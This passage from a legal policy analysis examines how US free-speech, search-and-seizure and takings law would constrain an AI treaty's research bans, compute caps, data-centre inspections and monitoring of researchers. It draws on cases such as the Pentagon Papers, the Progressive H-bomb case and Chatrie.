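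A Supreme Court decision on whether publishing model weights is speech would settle the most. If the Court ruled that it is not, companies would struggle to argue that the computing that produces the weights is speech, and a compute cap would be fairly safe. If it ruled that weights are fully protected, as Paradis argues, companies could claim that the right to publish them includes the right to make them, and every limit except the controls on chips would be in doubt. The xAI case will not decide this, because it concerns only what developers must disclose. A better test would be a challenge to a law that stopped an American company from releasing an open model, brought by both the company and scientists who wanted to study the model.

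## Free speech: bans on publishing research

A compute cap limits how developers use their chips, but not what they say. MIRI's draft would also forbid people to publish or teach the research it bans. This rule would be content-based because it would apply to a paper on the basis of its subject. It would also be a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. American judges are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech.

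A ban on experiments alone would be easier to defend. No court has recognised a general right to run experiments, so Congress could probably forbid laboratories from testing a new training method on much the same grounds that would let it cap the size of a training run. But a scientist who had worked out the method on paper could still publish it, and developers in other countries could then use it.

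### The rule against prior restraint

In 1927 a Minnesota court shut down the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the state could not silence a newspaper because of what it might print next, though officials could sue for libel after an article appeared. The Court left room for a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, a government could stop a newspaper from revealing when troopships would sail.

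Laws that punish people after they speak also discourage speech, but the accused can argue in court that the law is unconstitutional. Someone who defies a judge's order not to publish usually can't argue this about the order, even if a higher court later overturns it. A prior restraint therefore silences people while they appeal.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop it. Seventeen days after the first article, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). Six of the nine justices sided with the *Times* and the *Washington Post*, which had also obtained the papers. In a three-paragraph joint opinion, they said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban on publication.

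The justices explained their reasons separately. Hugo Black and William Douglas would never have let a court stop the publication of news. Potter Stewart thought some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute this test to the whole U.S. Supreme Court, but only Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. The test still matters a good deal, because a government that met it would probably have won with the votes of Stewart, White and the three dissenters.

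Several justices also pointed out that Congress had passed no law allowing courts to block the articles. A research ban written into a statute would not have that weakness.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the author, a freelance writer named Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and unclassified literature, wrote in broad conceptual terms, and made some errors. He wanted to show that official secrecy failed to protect the secret and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

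Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*' chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, wrote a column about the suit while it was under way. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explained how unusual the government's theory was. Under that theory, the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information, or even that an official had ever classified it. It only had to show that the information fit the Act's definition and that the publisher had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country.

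In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction blocking an article about the hydrogen bomb until a full trial. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country also needs large factories and skilled scientists to build the bomb. But it contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, a mistake nobody corrected for about a year.

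Warren saw three differences from the Pentagon Papers case. The Papers were historical documents, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute had covered them. He compared publishing the bomb's design to publishing troop movements in wartime, the exception in *Near*. He also doubted that the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Judge Warren's central argument was about the harm a mistaken ruling could do. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, whereas wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren called this a disparity of risk. He was reluctant to rule against the magazine, so he first offered the two sides a panel of five mediators. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars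 article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the magazine turned down the offer because its editors considered their rights non-negotiable.

The order did not keep the information secret for long. A researcher found a government report with similar details on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, but Warren refused to lift the order. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described what he had worked out in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Press Connection, another Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter in full on 16 September, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The Justice Department gave up the next day (*Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had just heard the case, but its entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979)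 is one word, "dismissed". Morland's article appeared that November.

### What the ruling is worth

The ruling has little formal weight as a precedent. It was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow, and the government abandoned the case before an appeals court could rule on it. Mark and Scher know of no other case that has directly tested automatic secrecy against the First Amendment.

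A lawyer defending a ban on AI research would still cite Warren's ruling, because Warren applied Stewart's test loosely. Stewart required certainty that the damage would occur, but Warren accepted that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster towards a weapon that would still take it years to build, and he called this damage direct and immediate. If speeding up a foreign weapons programme counts as immediate harm, publishing a paper that speeds up the arrival of superintelligence might too.

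The case also suggests that a ban on publishing research would be hard to enforce. The order bound the magazine but not the hobbyists who became interested in the subject because of the publicity, and it lasted less than six months. AI researchers could reconstruct and post a banned method much faster.

### The legal tools that exist

The Atomic Energy Act is the strongest secrecy law the United States has for private research. It classes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a university. Officials can later declassify it, and since 1954 they have had to consider whether release would create an undue risk. The Act does not cover AI. Prosecutors rarely use it for leaks. Mark and Scher cite the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was accused in 2008 of passing Israel documents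 that included nuclear secrets. Prosecutors charged him with espionage instead. A trial can force the government to confirm or reveal the secrets it wants to protect.

The government can also keep inventions secret when someone applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review an application, and if they think disclosure would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. Each order lasts a year but can be renewed, and more than 5,000 are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device, and the government withdrew it after academics protested. This power would apply to few AI papers, because most authors never apply for a patent and a method already posted online is no longer secret.

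Export controls reach further, since they can apply to a conversation. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same room, American law treats this as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has asylum. But the rules exempt published information, ordinary university courses and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally publish and share widely. Researchers lose the exemption for fundamental research if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. This exemption rests on a principle in a directive Ronald Reagan signed in 1985, that fundamental research should stay open and that the government should classify the work if national security requires secrecy.

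A government that pays for research can attach conditions. Between 2014 and 2017 the United States withheld new funding from some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Conditions that restrict speech are legally riskier. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract clause that required Stanford University to get approval before discussing early results of its artificial-heart research. Funding conditions would also have little effect on the largest AI companies, which don't depend on research grants.

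Employees can agree to limits on what they publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. It let the government take the profits from his book, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Private companies can also use confidentiality agreements, which the First Amendment does not restrict because it binds only the government. But these agreements protect the employer's information, so they do not stop an AI company from publishing its own methods.

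### What scientists have agreed to keep quiet

Voluntary restraint avoids most of these legal problems, and it has occasionally worked well. In 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, and some of his colleagues withheld results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite was suitable for controlling the neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. A history cited by Mark and Scher suggests that the German programme might have gone differently if its scientists had read the American result.

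The bird-flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 is a better test, because it took place in peacetime and the scientists wanted to publish. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government had funded both projects.

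In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could not compel them, but the journals held the papers back while they waited for a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work and later extended it to about a year.

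Nobody found a workable way to share the details with only some people. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The American board then considered revised papers and new information, including evidence that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had thought. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

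The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeals court later set that decision aside on procedural grounds.

Voluntary restraint delayed publication of the flu research by several months but did not prevent it, even though the conditions were unusually favourable. Only two laboratories and two journals were involved, one government had funded the work, and everyone could see why a contagious flu virus was dangerous. AI researchers, by contrast, can post a paper online without a journal's approval, and many don't think their work is dangerous. The details of the virus could also help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. Some AI capability research could similarly help people who study safety,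 so a system that shared banned papers only with approved readers would face the problem that the flu scientists could not solve.

### A classification scheme for AI research

Mark and Scher examine a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would give an agency power to classify sensitive AI research, including work done outside the government. Publishing classified research would carry penalties like those for revealing other secrets. They think the First Amendment would protect academic research fully but might protect commercial research less. An order against publication would be a "classic prior restraint". They distinguish this from a licensing system with clear rules and deadlines.

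The project's analysis concludes that a secrecy label would probably not be enough to block publication of research. The government would have to go to court to stop a particular publication, as it did with the Pentagon Papers, and show hard evidence of danger. The project's web page, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), calls the analysis a starting point and says the subject is outside the expertise of MIRI's technical team.

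The agency would also need to update its definitions quickly. Mark and Scher calculate that White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. That makes up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Algorithms could double in efficiency in about that time. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and existing exceptions for military and foreign affairs might already apply. But judges would probably distrust a limit on speech that officials could change so quickly.

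### Does extreme danger meet the test?

People who think superintelligence could kill everyone can adapt Warren's argument by saying that extinction would be irreparable, while a court that wrongly blocked a paper could allow its publication later. They could add that publication is the government's last chance to act, because nobody can recall a method once thousands of people have copied it.

Under this argument, the size of a danger can make up for its uncertainty. The Supreme Court accepted something similar in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders. Under the main opinion, judges had to weigh the gravity of an evil "discounted by its improbability". By 1969 the Court had limited the government much more strictly, allowing it to punish people for advocating crime only if their speech was intended and likely to produce lawless action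 almost at once. A judge who knows that history may distrust a government that asks to censor research because of a small chance of an enormous disaster.

The main reply is that general capability research lacks a direct and immediate link to harm. Suppose a paper explains how to train models more cheaply. For a catastrophe to follow, a developer would have to adopt the method, gather enough chips, evade the inspectors and produce a dangerous model, and people would then have to fail to contain it. If each of these five steps had a 50 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. Either figure could justify censorship under the approach in *Dennis*, but neither is close to the certainty required by Stewart's "surely". The government could also intervene at most of the steps without censoring anyone.

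A judge would also have to consider one paper at a time, while most of the danger comes from many papers together. If 30 equally important papers made training three times as efficient over a year, each would make it only about 4 percent more efficient. The government could hardly claim that any one paper would cause irreparable damage, even if all 30 together would ruin the treaty.

The government would have its best chance of justifying a ban if a single discovery defeated verification, such as a tested recipe for training a frontier model on home computers. Like Morland's article, it would offer a shortcut that nobody had published. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, though, which has one purpose, a cheaper training method would have thousands of harmless uses. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can do serious damage, but not that a particular training paper will.

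If a developer used a published method to build a model that caused mass deaths, and investigators could trace the deaths to the paper, judges would be more willing to block publication of the next such paper. The government's predictions of harm would become harder to believe if several large improvements in training spread widely without serious harm.

### A paper, a lecture and a memo

Suppose researchers at an American university find a way to train models with a fifth of the usual computing power. With their method, a developer could train a better model than DeepSeek's V3 while staying within MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The laws described above would not stop the researchers from posting a paper on the method, because it contains no nuclear data, they have not applied for a patent, and export rules exempt it as fundamental research.

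Under a research ban, the government could ask a judge to block a paper's publication, but it would probably lose, for the reasons above. It might not have time to ask, because the authors could post the paper before any official had heard of it. Prosecuting them afterwards would avoid the rule against prior restraint, but it would still punish them for the content of their speech, so a court would apply strict scrutiny. A statute limited to people who knew that a particular developer would use their advice to break the treaty would be much more likely to be upheld, but it would not cover researchers who published for everyone.

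Export rules let a researcher explain an unpublished method to a class that includes Chinese citizens if the lecture is part of a normal course or she intends to publish the work. The fundamental-research exemption would no longer apply if a company had paid for the research on condition that it stay secret. She might then need a licence to teach the foreign students if the subject were on the control list. Methods for designing advanced chips are more likely to be on that list than methods for training models.

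A ban on teaching would go further by stopping a professor from speaking to Americans as well. She could cite *Bernstein* and *Junger*, the encryption cases. Her foreign students could object too, because they live in the United States. The government has much more freedom to keep foreigners out. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) the Supreme Court let it refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist, although American professors had invited him to speak. Officials would therefore run less legal risk by denying visas to AI students than by censoring a professor, but her American students could still pass on what they learned.

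An internal company memo is the easiest of the three to keep secret. If an engineer at a frontier laboratory describes the same method to colleagues, her contract already forbids her to share it outside the company, and the company does not want to publish it. The government could ask the company to limit the memo to employees with security clearances, who would sign agreements like the one in *Snepp*. If export controls covered the method, the company would also need a licence to let foreign employees read the memo.

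But keeping the memo secret would not stop the company from using the method. A treaty would have to prevent that by limiting training runs, which raises fewer free-speech problems than banning the memo. The treaty would also have to exempt an engineer who showed the memo to inspectors because she thought her employer was breaking the rules. Otherwise, a secrecy law could silence the whistleblowers on whom verification depends.

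## Privacy: inspections, chip registers and monitoring of people

To enforce any limit on AI, the government would have to find out who owns chips and what people do with them. The Fourth Amendment restricts how it can do so. It forbids unreasonable searches and normally requires a judge's warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a violation. Businesses get less protection than people, and homes and private messages get the most. The table is a rough guide.

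| Measure | What the US government would probably need |
|---|---|
| Chip register | A statute |
| Routine inspection of a data centre | The owner's consent or an administrative warrant |
| Inspection of a site suspected of cheating | Consent or a warrant based on probable cause |
| Names and payments of cloud customers | A statute or a subpoena |
| Cloud customers' code, data and prompts | A warrant based on probable cause |
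| Interviews with researchers | Their agreement, or a subpoena that respects the right to silence |
| Researchers' private messages and movements | A warrant for each person |
| Search of a home for chips | Consent or a warrant |

A chip register raises the fewest difficulties. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let an agency demand reports from companies just to check that they were obeying the law. A duty to report chip sales would fit that precedent. Requiring chips to report their own location would be more open to legal challenge if people keep them at home, because the Court has treated monitoring a radio beeper as a search when it revealed that an object was inside a house.

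### Inspecting a data centre

Checking a data centre for compliance would be an administrative search, an inspection made without suspicion of a particular crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had refused to admit a housing inspector without a warrant. FindLaw's *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Property* quotes the Court as calling it "surely anomalous" to protect people fully only when officials suspect them of a crime. But the Court also made these warrants easy to get. Inspectors don't need evidence against a particular building if they have a sensible plan, such as visiting every block of flats that nobody has checked for five years.

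The U.S. Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement for inspections to commercial warehouses, according to LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches*. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court applied the requirement to workplace-safety inspections but recognised an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. *New York v. Burger* (1987) added junkyards to these industries. Even in closely regulated industries, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit when inspectors come and what they look at.

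Congress could declare AI a closely regulated industry, to allow inspections without a warrant, but judges might not accept this. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries, which EFF, a digital-rights group, lists as distributing alcohol, selling guns, mining and running junkyards. The danger of AI would help the government's case. The government would find it harder to show that data-centre owners had long expected unannounced inspections, since AI has had little regulation and many data centres also do ordinary work such as storing photographs. If a treaty relied on this exception, inspections could be blocked the first time a company refused entry, so its drafters would be wiser to plan for warrants.

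Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to hand over records on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they were punished. It did not question the duty to keep the records. Inspectors could likewise demand a data centre's logs without probable cause, if the company could first ask a judge to review the demand.

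Delaying an inspection until a hearing is a bigger problem with AI than with hotels. A company with 100,000 chips could finish a banned run within hours and delete its logs before the hearing. The Court said in *Patel* that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the hotel's register until the hearing. An AI statute could similarly let inspectors seal a copy of the logs at once and open it only after a judge has ruled.

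### What Congress did for chemical and nuclear inspectors

Congress has already written rules for international inspectors in the laws that carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Both laws are in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

Under the chemical weapons law, officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, officials can then get an administrative warrant without the owner being present. The judge must issue it promptly if officials swear, among other things, that the convention covers the plant and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. For some chemicals, that procedure is random selection by computer. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

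A challenge inspection, in which another country accuses the United States of cheating, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause if the owner refuses consent. This could be a serious obstacle under an AI treaty, because China might have good intelligence about a secret data centre but be unwilling to show an American judge how it got the information.

The president can also refuse any chemical inspection that may threaten national security, although Scher points out that the convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection. An AI law with the same clause would let a president keep Chinese inspectors out of a military data centre, probably the site they would most want to see.

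The U.S. Code sets similar rules for nuclear inspections. Officials can get an administrative warrant by showing either specific evidence that a company's reports are wrong or a plan based on neutral criteria. When the protocol requires access within two hours, they can enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows, which Congress left to the courts to decide. A company that refuses entry faces a civil fine of up to $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. A frontier AI company could easily afford that, so an AI law would need heavier penalties.

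Both laws were designed for occasional visits. The warrant rules allow only one or two routine inspections a year at most chemical plants, while a large data centre would need near-continuous monitoring. Nuclear power is a better model. According to Scher, federal inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Congress could similarly require a licence to operate more than a certain number of chips and make resident inspectors a condition of the licence. But it would have to leave out a clause in the chemical weapons law that bars the government from making people waive constitutional rights in return for a contract or benefit.

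### Records held by cloud companies

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which know who their customers are and how much computing they buy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

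Banking shows what a reporting system for computing might look like. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later rules, American banks must verify their customers' identities, report cash transactions over $10,000 and report suspicious activity. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's early record-keeping and reporting rules in 1974. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud computing, which would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models.

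A treaty would need such rules for Americans too. Suppose providers had to report every customer who rented enough computing for 10^22 FLOP, the point at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. That takes about 7,000 hours on a single H100 at 40 percent efficiency and, at $2 an hour, would cost about $14,000, not much more than the size of cash transaction that a bank must report. Banks file millions of these reports a year, and most of the people in them have done nothing wrong.

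The Supreme Court has begun to limit the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of location records from a suspect's phone company. Phone users have little choice about creating these records, which reveal much more about their lives than a list of dialled numbers does.

The next case began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had recorded its users' locations every two minutes or so, and it eventually gave police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search, even though the records covered only about two hours and users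 had chosen to turn on location recording. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The ruling matters for AI because Justice Elena Kagan compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but cover less than they did. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to Amazon purchases and Google searches.

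A cloud customer's name, payments and total computing use look most like the bank records in *Miller*, so the government could probably still require providers to report them. Code, training data and conversations with an AI model look more like emails. Detailed logs of how a customer uses the chips fall in between. Companies could argue that such logs are protected. Fenwick's *Supreme Court Reinforces Privacy Protections* predicts that lawyers will use *Chatrie* in disputes over other data that reveal people's behaviour and routines. The argument would be stronger for a person working alone than for a large company.

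Inspectors might also ask a provider to find every customer whose chip use looked like a banned training run. This resembles the search in *Chatrie*, which worked backwards from an event to a list of names. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it is still unclear whether police can write a valid warrant for even a location search of this kind. Requiring providers to report all use above a fixed amount would be legally safer, because they would not have to examine what customers were doing.

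Scanning prompts for banned research would be harder to defend. Companies may scan their own services, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government. But if a law orders a company to search, the search counts as the government's. American law on child abuse images follows this distinction by requiring providers to report images they find but not to look for them. A treaty could also rely on voluntary scanning, but companies may not want to search thoroughly.

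### Interviewing and watching researchers

Under MIRI's draft and its sister draft, inspectors would interview and track researchers. These measures need less new technology than the others but are the most difficult legally. Most of the researchers would have done nothing wrong, and expertise in machine learning is not evidence of a crime, so the government would have no probable cause to search them.

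Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at the plants they visit. American researchers could generally refuse such interviews. The government could subpoena them, but the Fifth Amendment lets people withhold answers that might incriminate them. A research ban would make that right more important, because ordinary questions about work would become questions about a possible crime. Companies have no such right and must hand over even incriminating documents.

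Prosecutors can make a person answer questions by promising not to use the answers against them. This might work well if inspectors cared more about finding a secret project than about punishing its staff. But the answers might also go to China, which could prosecute a researcher who travelled there. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that fear of foreign prosecution does not normally give someone a right to silence. It suggested that the rule might be different if countries had adopted similar criminal laws and the United States was gathering evidence for the others, and an AI treaty could create those conditions.

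Private messages have even more protection. Federal law generally allows investigators to tap a phone only if they also show a judge that other methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. Since *Chatrie*, investigators probably need a warrant to get even two hours of a researcher's phone location data. They could get one for a person they had good reason to suspect, but not for all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences.

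The government would have more freedom to monitor people at work. Employers can already monitor work computers if they tell their staff, and Scher suggests letting inspectors oversee such software at high-risk organisations. If a law required the monitoring, it would become a government search, but not necessarily an illegal one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed mandatory drug tests for railway workers after serious accidents, without a warrant or any suspicion, because public safety required them. Courts might allow monitoring of the work computers of a few thousand people at frontier laboratories for the same reason. Reading the messages those people send at home would be much harder to justify.

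Lie detectors, which Scher ranks low, face legal as well as scientific obstacles. A 1988 US law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. The CIA and the National Security Agency test their own staff, but people who apply for those jobs know the conditions.

### Who pays if a secret leaks

AI companies would worry more about their trade secrets than about their employees' privacy. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given regulators test data on its pesticides. The Court said the company could claim compensation if regulators disclosed data that the government had promised to keep secret. But Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress had warned companies that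 regulators might disclose it, because the company then knew that possible disclosure was a condition of getting a permit to sell pesticides.

Congress could give AI companies the same warning before they applied for permission to train a model, which would weaken their claims over anything they submitted later but might not defeat them. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Court said the government could not treat ordinary commerce as a special benefit and make people give up property in exchange for it. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A company would argue that training a model is ordinary commerce, and the government would argue that it is more like selling pesticides.

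*Monsanto* gives companies a right to compensation, not a right to keep inspectors out. The U.S. chemical weapons law makes that right easier to use. A company can sue the United States if it shows that an inspector probably took or leaked its secrets, and the government must then disprove the claim. The company must first give a year's notice, during which officials try to settle the claim through diplomacy. Judges consider, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere soon after the inspection.

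That evidence would be less useful in AI, where companies often reach the same idea within months. If a Chinese laboratory announced a similar training method half a year after an inspection, it might have stolen the method, bought it from a former employee or invented it. Taxpayers could owe billions of dollars if courts blamed the inspectors too readily, but companies would have no remedy if courts demanded clear proof.

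The chemical law also requires sanctions on a foreign government that knowingly helps an inspector leak an American company's secrets. The sanctions last at least five years and include a ban on landings by the country's state-owned airlines, though the president can waive them. If an AI treaty had the same rule, one dishonest inspector could cause a crisis between the two countries whose cooperation it most needs.

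### Proof without disclosure

Some of these conflicts would disappear if a company could prove that it was obeying the rules without revealing its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its model and then prove that a training run of fewer than 10^24 FLOP had produced the model, without showing the weights, code or data. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it describes, so the method is not yet practical for frontier training runs.

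On-site checks are closer to being ready for use. Inspectors could have parts of a training run repeated inside the data centre, or have an AI model review the company's code, and receive only the result. Scher warns that inspectors would need to know that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the model.

These methods could also make a search easier to defend in court. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a chemical test of white powder was not a search, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a right to keep illegal drugs secret. A device that revealed only whether someone had run a banned training run might qualify for the same reason. But the device would have to be very reliable, and inspectors would still need a right to enter the building and install it. The Court has also refused to apply this reasoning to a drug-sniffing dog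 on the porch of a house. At a minimum, a judge is more likely to approve a warrant for a single yes-or-no answer than one for all of a company's code, and a company would have little basis for claiming compensation if its secrets never left the building.

A company could prove every statement about its official data centre and still run a secret one, because no proof about declared chips can show that it has no others. Cryptography also can't show what a researcher is thinking or, as Baker and colleagues point out, whether the rule itself makes anyone safer. They also warn that verification without restraint could concentrate information and power. They focus on very large projects partly to leave smaller users alone, which is an attractive compromise if small users can't do anything catastrophic.

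### If a few chips were enough

The number of places inspectors had to watch would depend on how many chips a dangerous training run needed. The table shows the maximum number of clusters of each size that the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could form. The real number of small clusters would be much lower, because most of the chips are in large data centres.

| Chips needed | Most clusters possible | Where inspectors would have to look |
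|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 202 | The largest data centres |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | Large data centres |
| 1,000 | 20,200 | Ordinary data centres |
| 100 | 202,000 | Companies and universities |
| 16 | About 1.3 million | Offices and small laboratories |
| 1 | 20.2 million | Anywhere, including homes |

Inspectors could visit every site in the first two rows with administrative warrants or licence conditions. By the fifth row they would be visiting small businesses, and they would have to search private property to find unregistered chips. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a 1981 case about mines that officials generally need a warrant to search a home, even where they can inspect a business without one.

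A treaty agency might look for unusual electricity use. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house where they suspected a man of growing marijuana under lamps. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city in Illinois was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city wanted to manage its grid, not catch criminals, but said its answer might change if the police had easy access to the data. That reasoning might not apply to a treaty agency, which would be collecting the data to find lawbreakers.

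### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

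Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from sand, metal and glass with a microwave oven. Governments could not ban materials that everyone uses. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, and even if police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight cities would be destroyed. He concludes that civilisation could survive such a discovery only with extremely effective policing, which might require nearly constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines people wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and software that flags suspicious behaviour to human officers.

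Bostrom does not recommend building this surveillance system now, but he argues that governments might want the ability to introduce it quickly, because nobody can be confident that the urn contains no black ball. If someone could train an uncontrollable superintelligence on a home computer, AI would be a black ball, and a single failure to prevent such training would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

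The most serious objection to universal surveillance is that it could itself lead to catastrophe. A government that sees everything can find its opponents before they organise, so a tyranny with this power might never end. Bostrom acknowledges the danger but can't remove it, because a system able to stop every terrorist could also stop every dissident. The Supreme Court worried about a much weaker system in *Chatrie*, when it said that phone records gave the government a "virtual panopticon". Universal surveillance would be unconstitutional in the United States unless judges abandoned most of the law described above.

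Monitoring everyone might also fail. If software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 each day, officers would have 80,000 false alarms a day to investigate worldwide. AI research could be harder to detect than bomb-making, because it can look like any other programming, while making a bomb requires handling physical parts. The officials who ran the system would be in the best position to build a superintelligence without being caught.

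AI also differs from Bostrom's bomb because frontier training currently needs chips that governments can control without watching everyone. If a dangerous model is possible at all, his argument is therefore a reason to act while training still needs large data centres. But it can also support the view that governments should prepare defences instead, because no acceptable amount of surveillance would keep a cheap technology secret for long.

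How much a treaty would intrude on privacy therefore depends mainly on how little hardware is needed to produce a dangerous model. Nobody knows that amount, and it is likely to fall. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 of today's chips and algorithms improve threefold a year, the same run would need only 16 chips in a little under six years, or in about three and a half years if they improve sixfold a year. Limits on research could slow this decline, but enforcing them requires monitoring people, which is the kind of monitoring American law restricts most.

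Researchers could choose a few existing models and measure each year how few chips are needed to match them. If that number stopped falling at around a thousand, governments could enforce a cap mostly by inspecting data centres and checking sales records. If it kept falling towards one, they would eventually have to search homes or give up the cap.

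## When a treaty meets a constitution or human rights law

The American limits on searches and censorship come mostly from the Constitution, so Congress can't repeal them by passing a law. Nor could a president avoid them by promising China a research ban, because a treaty can give the federal government more power over the states but can't take away individual rights. European courts treat treaties in much the same way, though they let governments restrict more speech.

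### What a treaty adds to federal power

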